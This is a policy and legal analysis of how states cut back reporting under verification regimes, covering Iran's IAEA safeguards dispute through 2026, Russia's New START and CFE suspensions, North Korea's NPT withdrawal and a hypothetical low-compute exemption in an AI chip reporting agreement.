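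That is a serious weakness, though the clause is still better than a blanket exclusion. The 400 kilograms remain in the agency's records, and the state has to account for them when the submarine is retired. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not cover AI systems used solely for national security. The protection the clause provides will depend on the details of each arrangement. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the agency was still consulting states that plan naval reactors about their arrangements.

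### Emergencies and limited capacity

Human rights law lets a state temporarily set aside some of its obligations without first getting anyone's agreement. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) allows this, known as derogation, only during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires, may not breach its other duties under international law, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Some protections stay in force even then, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

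A state that derogates from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why. It must notify them again when the derogation ends. A government that derogates to restrict public meetings after a coup attempt must therefore report more than it did before. Nuclear protocols, by contrast, reduce the information a state must report.

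Because no one has to approve the step, the system depends on states sending these notices, and some have not. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, complained in *General Comment No. 29* (2001) that it had sometimes learned of an emergency only while examining a state's regular report. But people living under a curfew can see it, and journalists or opposition parties may tell the committee what the government did not. Few outsiders would notice if a government stopped counting the chips in a data centre, so a self-declared exemption would be riskier for chip counts.

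The Paris Agreement (2015) trusts the reporting state even more. Every two years its parties report on their emissions and on progress towards their climate pledges. Article 13 gives flexibility to developing countries that need it because of their limited capacity, and the detailed rules of 2018 state where they may use it. Most countries must report seven greenhouse gases, for example, but a country using this flexibility may usually keep to carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. It may also usually begin its yearly figures in 2020 instead of 1990. The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to submit the information at all. (Any other country that misses a whole report is in default and cannot call that flexibility.)

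A country that uses the flexibility must name the provision, briefly explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will improve. The experts who review its report may not question whether it really lacked that capacity. This is reasonable when a ministry with few statisticians would otherwise submit no report, and readers of an inventory that covers only three gases can see which ones are missing. But no outside event restores the full duty. The country can move its own target date, and reviewers cannot tell it that it is now able to do more.

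### A low-compute exemption for Norland

A well-designed clause that lets a state report less has four parts: a condition the state must meet, a notice, a limit on what the state may leave out, and an event that restores the full duty. The Paris rules have the first three but let the country decide what restores the full duty. The original nuclear protocol had all four, but it failed because inspectors could not check whether a state met the condition, and the event that restored the full duty came too late.

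Suppose Norland joined its data-centre agreement years ago, when it had one 60-megawatt site with 4,000 AI chips. Its neighbours would have learned little from a quarterly list of one unchanging building. The agreement could let any party with fewer than 20,000 chips send a yearly statement instead.

The negotiators would first have to decide how to count chips. A plain count would treat an old processor like a new one, so they could weight each chip by its performance, much as the nuclear rules weight uranium by enrichment. If Norland replaced its 4,000 chips with 4,000 that were six times as fast, its weighted total would rise to 24,000 and the exemption would end, even if the site drew no more power. The total should also cover the whole country, so that Norland would gain nothing by measuring each building on a campus separately, as its ministry did when it dropped three sites from the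 April list.

Norland would still send one full list at the start, and inspectors would keep the right to visit. Without these two requirements, the agreement would repeat the mistake of 1974, when a state could report less by saying it held little nuclear material, and nobody could visit to check.

The full reporting duty should return when a company orders enough chips to pass the threshold or when the government permits a site that could hold them, whichever comes first. A company can install thousands of chips within weeks in a hall that already has power, so if the duty returned only once the total passed 20,000, the neighbours might not learn of a large cluster until it was already running. The nuclear model helps less here, because a government normally knows when it authorises a reactor, but a chip order is a private contract. Norland's ministry would hear of the order only if domestic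 law made the company report it. Countries that export chips could report their shipments as a check. Neither measure would catch a Norland company that rents computing power in Estmark, so Estmark would have to count those chips in its own total.

The exemption should also expire, say after three years, unless the parties' council renews it. The nuclear protocols had no end date, so 13 states could keep terms that the Board had rejected two decades earlier. Renewal would require some paperwork from a small ministry, but it would let the council tighten the terms for everyone without persuading each government separately. A state that did not apply for renewal would have to submit full quarterly lists again.

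## What happened when Iran stopped reporting to nuclear inspectors?

Iran has cut back its reporting to the IAEA several times since 2006 while remaining in the NPT. It ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1974. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed undeclared nuclear facilities, and inspectors later confirmed part of the group's account. Iran took on further duties in 2003. In February it accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and in December it signed an additional protocol.

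*Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, covers the history of all three instruments. They bound Iran to different degrees, so it matters which one Iran stopped following.

| What Iran stopped | When | How it bound Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Additional protocol | February 2006 and February 2021 | Iran signed it and applied it voluntarily, but never ratified it |
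| Modified Code 3.1 | March 2007 and February 2021 | Iran accepted it in 2003 as part of the subsidiary arrangements, which only both sides together can change |
| Cooperation under the safeguards agreement | July 2025 | The agreement is a treaty that lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT |

### The return to the 180-day rule

In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's past concealment amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol, which it had been applying voluntarily. The Board had urged Iran to keep to the protocol and ratify it, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no international obligation required Iran to do so at the time.

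In March 2007 Iran told the agency that it would also stop following modified Code 3.1 and return to the old deadline of 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. Iran had less freedom to do this, because Article 39 of its safeguards agreement provides that the subsidiary arrangements "may be extended or changed by agreement between" Iran and the agency. The two sides had agreed on the modified code in 2003, so Iran needed the agency's consent to go back, but the agency asked it to reconsider. The agreement also contains no mechanism for either side to suspend part of the arrangements on its own.

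Iran used its decision to stop reporting to justify withholding information about two reactors. It was building one at Arak, whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran refused to send updated designs for that reactor and kept inspectors from checking the building until August 2009. The other was planned at Darkhovin. Iran sent preliminary information about it in September 2009, and the agency had to ask for clarification.

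In March 2009, the agency's legal adviser considered Iran's failure to provide the designs "inconsistent with" its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that the failure in itself breached the safeguards agreement.

The agency's model agreement suggests why. It requires a state to send design information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, but leaves the exact deadline to the subsidiary arrangements. A state that reports 180 days before the material arrives misses the deadline in the modified code, but can still claim to have met the agreement's looser wording. The adviser was firmer about Iran's refusal to let inspectors into Arak, calling it inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Article 48 of that agreement allows the agency to send inspectors to verify designs.

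The difference matters because the Board reports states to the Security Council for non-compliance with their safeguards agreements. If submitting design information late breaches only the subsidiary arrangements, a state can keep inspectors uninformed for years without giving the Board a clear reason to report it.

### Fordow

Iran told the agency in September 2009 that it was building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. Such a plant uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer, material for weapons.

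Under modified Code 3.1, Iran should have reported the Fordow enrichment plant when it decided to build it. The older rule required a report only 180 days before uranium arrived, and Iran argued that it had therefore reported in time. If such a plant takes three years to build, the older rule lets a state keep it secret from inspectors for the first two and a half.

Iran's argument may fail even if its premises are accepted. If the government decided to build Fordow before March 2007, it made that decision while it still accepted the modified code. The agency asked when Iran made the decision, but by November 2015 Iran had not provided all the information.

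Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, reported in November 2009 that Iran's failure to declare Fordow on time was "inconsistent with" its safeguards obligations. The Board used the same phrase in a resolution later that month, but about Iran's obligations under the subsidiary arrangements, and it made no formal finding of non-compliance. It has never made such a finding based solely on the 2007 decision or the missing designs.

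In 2010 the Security Council gave the duty a firmer basis by requiring Iran, in Resolution 1929, to comply with modified Code 3.1. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so Iran could no longer defend itself by distinguishing the safeguards agreement from its subsidiary arrangements. Iran still did not comply with most of the Council's demands. It sent the updated Arak design in February 2014, after an interim agreement with six governments.

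### What Iran stopped in 2021

The interim agreement led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2016 Iran resumed applying the additional protocol and modified Code 3.1, and the earlier Security Council demands lapsed.

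The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. From July 2019, inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. Iran pointed to a passage in the deal that let it treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected this argument in 2020, although the US government has read the deal as allowing this response.

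On 15 February 2021 Iran notified the IAEA that it would stop applying both the additional protocol and modified Code 3.1. It had a reasonable case for stopping the protocol, which it had never ratified and had resumed as part of a deal that the United States had abandoned. That case does not extend to the code, which Iran had accepted twelve years before the deal. The IAEA Board took this position in its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), citing Article 39 and describing the code as a legal obligation that Iran "cannot modify or suspend unilaterally".

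The agency tried to limit the damage from the end of the voluntary measures. On 21 February 2021, two days before Iran's decision took effect, the two sides agreed on a stopgap of up to three months, which they later extended by a month. Cameras and other instruments would keep recording, and Iran would store the data and hand them over if it returned to the JCPOA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the arrangement "a temporary solution" and said it did not replace the additional protocol. He hoped it would let the agency rebuild its continuity of knowledge.

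The recordings were useful only if they had no gaps, and gaps soon appeared. In June 2021 an attack damaged agency equipment at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the four cameras there. That September Iran let inspectors service equipment at other sites but not at Karaj. It said the servicing agreement did not cover Karaj because of a security investigation. Grossi replied that the agreement excluded no site. The agency had installed new cameras at Karaj by the end of December.

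In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran over a separate investigation, and at Iran's request the agency removed all the equipment it had installed to monitor the JCPOA. Some monitoring returned in 2023, including cameras in centrifuge workshops, but by November Grossi was reporting that progress had stopped. Iran no longer records the data it had promised to store.

### The finding of June 2025

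The separate investigation led to the Board's next formal finding of non-compliance. Since 2019 the agency had reported particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that the sites had been part of an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it was moved to a location the agency does not know.

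Iran insisted that it had declared everything it was required to. It suggested that saboteurs might have spread the particles and complained that the agency was relying on false documents from Israel. The agency accepted a possible explanation for one site but not for the other two.

A second problem involved an old laboratory in Tehran, where inspectors found in 2022 that the amount of uranium Iran had declared did not match what they could verify. Iran sent corrected accounts in February 2024, and the agency considered the discrepancy settled. In October, Iran withdrew the corrections, which reopened the discrepancy. A state can therefore reduce what inspectors know by withdrawing a report as well as by not sending one.

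On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over the undeclared material and activities since 2019 "constitutes non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. In the resolution's preamble, the Board also criticised Iran for abandoning modified Code 3.1, but it did not include this in the finding. So sixteen years after the legal adviser's opinion, the Board called the code a legal obligation but still did not treat abandoning it, by itself, as a breach of the safeguards agreement.

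That same day Iran wrote to the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and that inspectors could examine the design information at the plant. Under modified Code 3.1, the agency would have received the design as soon as Iran decided to build. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that morning. A year later Grossi reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

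### The suspension law and the Cairo agreement

The United States joined the attacks about a week after they began. The attacks damaged seven facilities that held nuclear material. The agency stopped its checks, and by the end of June it had pulled all its inspectors out of the country for their safety.

On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran said it did so because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because of safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) said the law required the suspension to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions had been met. This went further than Iran's earlier steps, which concerned voluntary measures and deadlines, because it made Iran's performance of a treaty in force depend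 on domestic law and a decision by its own officials.

The agency kept asking for reports, arguing that the attacks obliged Iran, under its safeguards agreement, to send a special report without delay on the damaged facilities and the material in them. Iran answered that the agreement had no provisions for wartime, and in September its security council announced that any such report would need the council's approval. The IAEA (2025) later noted that by 3 September Iran had sent no accounts of nuclear material for any facility since the attacks. Inspectors had returned to only one site, the Bushehr power reactor, on 27 and 28 August.

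On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections and notifications would restart. Grossi said it covered every nuclear facility in Iran and provided for reports on the bombed sites. Iran considered the new agreement necessary because the safeguards agreement did not deal with war. Grossi maintained that the agency needed no new protocol to inspect damaged facilities. In his view, the Cairo agreement only set out practical steps for carrying out duties Iran already had.

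The Cairo arrangement lasted little more than two months. In late September France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions over Iran's breaches of the JCPOA. Iran said it would stay in the NPT but suspend the arrangement, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). In his statement to the Board on 19 November (IAEA, 2025), Grossi nevertheless said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding precise information on Iran's uranium and access to verify it. Iran declared the arrangement terminated the same day.

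In the weeks before the collapse, much of the reporting depended on Iran's choice. Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged plants while its suspension law was in force, but it withheld the accounts of its enriched uranium, which the Board most wanted.

### War and the vote of September 2026

On 2 February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped almost all of its safeguards work in Iran. Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at every declared nuclear facility. After the 2025 war it had lost that continuity only at the attacked sites, because inspectors could still visit the others.

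The Board still held back from reporting Iran to the Security Council, although the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, obliges the Board to report a finding of non-compliance. According to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement on behalf of four Western governments, the Board delayed the report when it made the finding in June 2025, and again in September and November 2025 and March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The four governments argued that more time was unlikely to change Iran's behaviour, since it had allowed no inspections between the June and September meetings.

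On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The resolution asks Grossi to send the Security Council and the UN General Assembly his latest report, this resolution and two earlier ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Board reported its finding almost fifteen months after making it, compared with less than five months in 2005 and 2006.

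The report to the Council imposes no new sanctions by itself, and China and Russia can veto any that others propose. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). He seems right about sanctions, but the vote did end a delay that was hard to reconcile with the Statute.

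Inspectors visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, within a week of the vote, but got no access elsewhere. On 13 November Grossi issued a new report urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards bringing inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Earlier that month, Iran had said inspections would not resume "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", which meant above all American threats to attack again, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Grossi repeated his proposal to the Board on 18 November. By then Iran had withheld its accounts of the bombed sites from the agency for more than sixteen months.

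### Iran's defence

Iran denies it is in breach. After the September vote, its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance. Whether he is right depends partly on when the Board made its finding, and published accounts disagree about the date. The Congressional Research Service dates it to 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

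The texts of the two resolutions support the earlier date. In the June 2025 resolution, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In the resolution of 10 June 2026 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), the Board only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the non-compliance. The failures covered by the finding concern undeclared sites and began in 2019, so the attacks cannot have caused them.

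Baghaei has a better point about what came afterwards. The Board's 2026 resolution also counts the previous year's missing information and access as part of Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance. The attacks clearly contributed to that failure, and the agency itself withdrew its inspectors because of them, so not every missed inspection since June 2025 can be attributed to the suspension law.

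Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". This may be true of a collapsed tunnel in a country under attack, and Grossi accepted in 2025 that some damaged places would be physically hard to reach. But impossibility in treaty law excuses only what a state truly cannot do, and Iran could still report what each plant held before the attacks and what its officials know of the material now. Araghchi told the public in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Iran could give the agency the same information in a report. Later in September 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. This makes the refusal look more like a bargaining position than an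 inability to comply.

Security is Iran's more serious argument. A report on where its 60 per cent enriched uranium is kept could help an enemy choose its next target, and the United States, which has bombed Iran twice, helped sponsor the Board's resolutions. Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026) published a note in which Iran's mission in Vienna complained that Grossi's public statements gave useful material to people with hostile intentions. The danger could justify keeping precise locations from other states, or perhaps delaying reports of them during bombing. It is less clear why it would justify withholding from the agency the total weight of the uranium, or the accounts of undamaged plants whose locations are already public.

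The mission also argued that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. But the absence of such rules does not permit suspension, and under the International Law Commission's guidance, an armed conflict does not automatically suspend a treaty. The agreement provides for special reports on lost material, and losing track of several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium in an air raid seems to warrant one.

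Iran's last complaint is that the agency has become political. The mission objected that Grossi had not condemned the attacks, that the agency had reopened questions it had settled, and that its reports cited Security Council resolutions that Iran considers expired. Some of this is fair. IAEA member states have declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law and the agency's Statute, so Iran had reason to expect a strong response. China and Russia agree with Iran that the old resolutions have lapsed. But even if the agency handled the attacks badly, Iran must still declare its uranium, because that duty comes from the 1974 agreement, which does not depend on the director general's public statements or the disputed resolutions.

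Grossi responded in a June 2026 report to member states that Iran could not suspend safeguards "under any circumstances", according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. A week later the Board stressed that the agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". Taken literally, Grossi's statement is too broad, because general treaty law allows suspension on a few narrow grounds, such as temporary impossibility. The Board's wording is closer to the safeguards agreement, which gives neither side a right to suspend it. Even if Iran had a valid ground outside the agreement, that ground would have to cover each duty Iran has stopped performing, including those it could fulfil by sending a letter.

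### What inspectors can no longer know

Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60. If Iran enriched the stock further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's standard, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it cannot verify this figure and does not know how much of the rest survived.

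The agency does not know where the uranium is, but this does not prove that Iran has moved it towards a weapon. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Najafi said the same in April. The agency says it cannot confirm or exclude anything, and wrote in its November 2026 report that it is "not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted no declared material.

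Inspectors could recover part of this knowledge by comparing whatever uranium they find with their last estimate of 440.9 kilograms. If they recovered 210 kilograms, they would still have to account for the other 230.9. Some might lie under concrete, and some might have leaked out as gas when bombs broke the containers. If Iran had sent a special report in July 2025, inspectors would at least have had a dated claim to test. After more than a year, digging and the decay of evidence make it harder to tell genuine losses from theft or diversion.

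The agency has no such starting point for centrifuges. Apart from limited monitoring, it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. In June 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of how many Iran had made and still possessed, and wrote that this knowledge "cannot be restored". The same applies to heavy water and to uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in a declared hall, but without a reliable total they cannot work out how many others Iran might have in storage.

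The two gaps make each other worse, because a stock of 60 per cent uranium is more dangerous when inspectors do not know where all the machines that could enrich it further are. Iran stopped the voluntary monitoring of its centrifuge workshops more than four years before it suspended cooperation under the binding agreement, while it was still declaring its uranium. When it stopped accounting for the uranium too, the agency already lacked a current record of the centrifuges.

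## How did other states respond when Russia and North Korea suspended their duties?

Arms control treaties usually make rivals report to each other, so a state that stops receiving reports can stop sending its own. The United States did this to Russia under New START, and NATO countries had already done it under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. North Korea, like Iran, reported to the IAEA, which owed neither country reports that it could withhold in return. Other governments therefore responded to North Korea's noncompliance with deals and sanctions.

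### Russia stops reporting under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Each also sent the other a full set of data every March and September, with notices in between when missiles moved or changed status. A joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with problems. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023).

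Russia began cutting back on its duties before it announced any suspension. Russia and the United States had paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States gave notice of an inspection in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. It relied on a treaty clause that allows temporary exemptions, and argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States answered that the clause covers specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the joint commission four days before its start, then refused to set a new date.

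President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing from it. The treaty had a withdrawal clause, but Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out that it had no clause on suspension. On 28 February Putin signed the decision into law, and Russia formally notified Washington of the suspension and stopped sending treaty notices.

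### Russia's two legal grounds

Russia claimed that the United States had materially breached the treaty and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Both grounds appear in the Vienna Convention. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that the United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. Russia is a party, but the rules therefore apply between the two mainly as customary law.

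The alleged breach concerned submarine missile launchers and B-52H bombers that the United States had converted so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. Russia doubted the conversions. On 1 March 2023 the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so if even one converted launcher still counted, the country was over the limit.

The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) replied that the conversions worked, that the two sides had agreed on extra voluntary measures to reassure Russia, and that Russian inspectors could examine the results. It also denied that visas or flight routes prevented inspections. Russia had not requested one since February 2020. A state that does not use its right to check an alleged breach has a weak case for suspending the treaty over it.

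Russia argued that circumstances had changed because Washington was seeking its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and beyond, contrary to the principles in New START's preamble. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, answered that American aid to Ukraine did not affect the basis of the treaty or transform the duties under it (cited in Parsie, *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, 2024). They are surely right about the duties, since listing missiles was the same task in March 2023 as in March 2021.

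An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, adds that Russia cannot use this plea because its own unlawful invasion of Ukraine caused the change. Ukraine was not a party to New START, so this argument works only if Russia also owed the United States a duty not to invade Ukraine. It probably did, because the UN Charter's ban on the use of force protects all members' interests.

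Russia claimed to suspend the whole treaty, as a plea of changed circumstances normally requires. It then promised to keep to the numerical limits voluntarily, which its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called "a gesture of goodwill", according to the Arms Control Association. In Russia's view, therefore, the United States had no legal right to the limits or to the reports that would show whether Russia was keeping to them.

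### The American countermeasures

On 14 March 2023 the United States told Russia that its suspension of New START was legally invalid, so each further failure to perform would be another breach. It also proposed an emergency meeting of the joint commission, but Russia refused. The United States then stopped performing its own duties in two stages, as the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out.

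| Duty or practice | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on its territory | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and aircraft clearances as of 1 June 2023 |
| Notices of movements and changes | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Flight data from missile tests | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Announced on 1 June 2023 that it would send none |
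| Notices of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement | Said it would continue | Continued |
| Limits on weapons | Said it would keep them voluntarily | Kept them as a treaty duty |

The United States withheld its March data only after Russia had confirmed that it would not send its own. On 15 May the United States still published its totals, which were 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia did not receive the figures for individual facilities that the full data set also contained.

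These steps fit the rules on countermeasures well. The United States had demanded that Russia comply, and it gave notice of each measure. It withheld only what Russia was already withholding, and it could resume everything it had stopped. Flight data differs from the other items because the United States had no duty to share it. The treaty required an exchange only for a number of launches that both sides had agreed on, and they had agreed on none.

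Officials said the measures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, as the rules require. But in June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, also said they would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow, and would uphold reciprocity. The measures could serve these other aims even if Russia never sent another report.

Russia never resumed its duties under New START. In Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, a State Department official says Moscow "refused to change their current course" in talks held the week before 2 June. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records that throughout 2024 Russia sent no data or notices, admitted no inspectors and attended no commission meetings.

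By then the missing reports had weakened American confidence that Russia was keeping to the limits. Russia's data had given the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. During an inspection, Russia then had to declare the number on each missile there, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The missing reports would have caused much less doubt if that figure had been 1,300. The U.S. State Department concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during much of 2024 and may at times have exceeded it by a small number.

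Russia's suspension was still in effect when New START expired on 5 February 2026, almost three years after Russia stopped sending its notices. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post from the Fordham International Law Journal, notes that the Vienna Convention sets no maximum length for a suspension, so even a valid suspension could have lasted until the treaty expired.

In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea", but that the United States never formally replied. As described in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the offer covered the ceilings on weapons and did not mention data or inspections. After the treaty expired, Lavrov told the Russian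 parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Neither country is now required to send the other the reports that would show whether it is keeping to them.

### The treaty on conventional forces

Russia had earlier suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. The treaty's parties, about thirty by 2007, exchanged detailed data on their forces every year and accepted inspections. Russia stopped doing both in December 2007.

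Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007), written when Putin first announced the planned suspension, links it to Russian anger over a planned missile defence system in Europe. Russia also complained that NATO members had not ratified a revised version of the treaty. The treaty let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it gave no right to suspend, and the other parties had not consented to a suspension. The treaty did not limit missile defences, so building them did not breach it.

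A state that leaves the treaty must give notice, and it then loses the other parties' reports. Russia suspended its duties but stayed a party, and NATO countries kept sending it their data for almost four years while they looked for a diplomatic solution. These differences count against an argument that a government in Russia's position might make, that a right to leave includes a smaller right to pause.

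In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies in the conventional forces treaty stopped sending data to Russia and stopped accepting its inspections, but continued to exchange data with the remaining parties. Each party delivered its data to the others, so it could leave Russia out without depriving anyone else. This avoided the difficulty that Norland faced when it sent one list to an inspectorate serving all its neighbours.

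Russia did not resume full reporting. The United States never recognised the suspension, but Chatham House judges that this made no material difference to Russia's conduct. In November 2023 Russia completed its withdrawal, and the NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. The parties that had kept exchanging data for sixteen years after Russia stopped then lost their legal framework for doing so.

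### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. It declared a small amount of plutonium, but the IAEA's measurements suggested it had made more. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing American military exercises with South Korea and accusing the agency of bias.

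The treaty requires three months' notice, so the withdrawal was to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced that it had suspended the withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary. It then claimed a special status that let it decide how much inspection to accept. The IAEA maintained that the whole safeguards agreement still applied.

Other governments sent no reports to North Korea that they could withhold in response, because South Korea and Japan declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. The United States offered a deal, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed full inspections, including a thorough check of North Korea's plutonium accounts, until the reactors were partly built. It collapsed in late 2002 after the United States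 accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

Neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending a withdrawal notice, though the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke one before it takes effect. If North Korea's suspension in June 1993 only paused the three-month notice period, its withdrawal took effect on 11 January 2003. If the suspension cancelled the notice, North Korea needed to give a new one and could not have left before April 2003. The notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare, which they lose if a state can pause it on the last day, resume it ten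 years later and leave the next day.

The dispute has continued past April 2003, when a disagreement over the notice period alone should have ended, because some governments do not accept North Korea's January announcement as a valid notice. The treaty requires a withdrawing state to explain what extraordinary events have forced it to leave, and North Korea was reviving a notice based on events a decade old. It had also been in breach of its safeguards agreement when it gave the original notice. However, the NPT lets each state decide for itself whether such events exist and names no body to review the decision.

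Nobody has given a binding answer on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT took effect. Chairs of later NPT conferences avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate in the care of the secretariat. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, but did not rule on whether it had already left. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Governments have reason to leave the matter open. Accepting that North Korea is out would show other states that a government can break its safeguards agreement and then leave, while insisting that it is still a member would mean that the NPT has a member with nuclear weapons and no inspections.

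### Does reciprocity fail?

The American measures against Russia met Sullivan's standard of equality, because from June 2023 neither side received the other's reports, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. Withholding data under the conventional forces treaty also achieved equality without restoring Russia's compliance.

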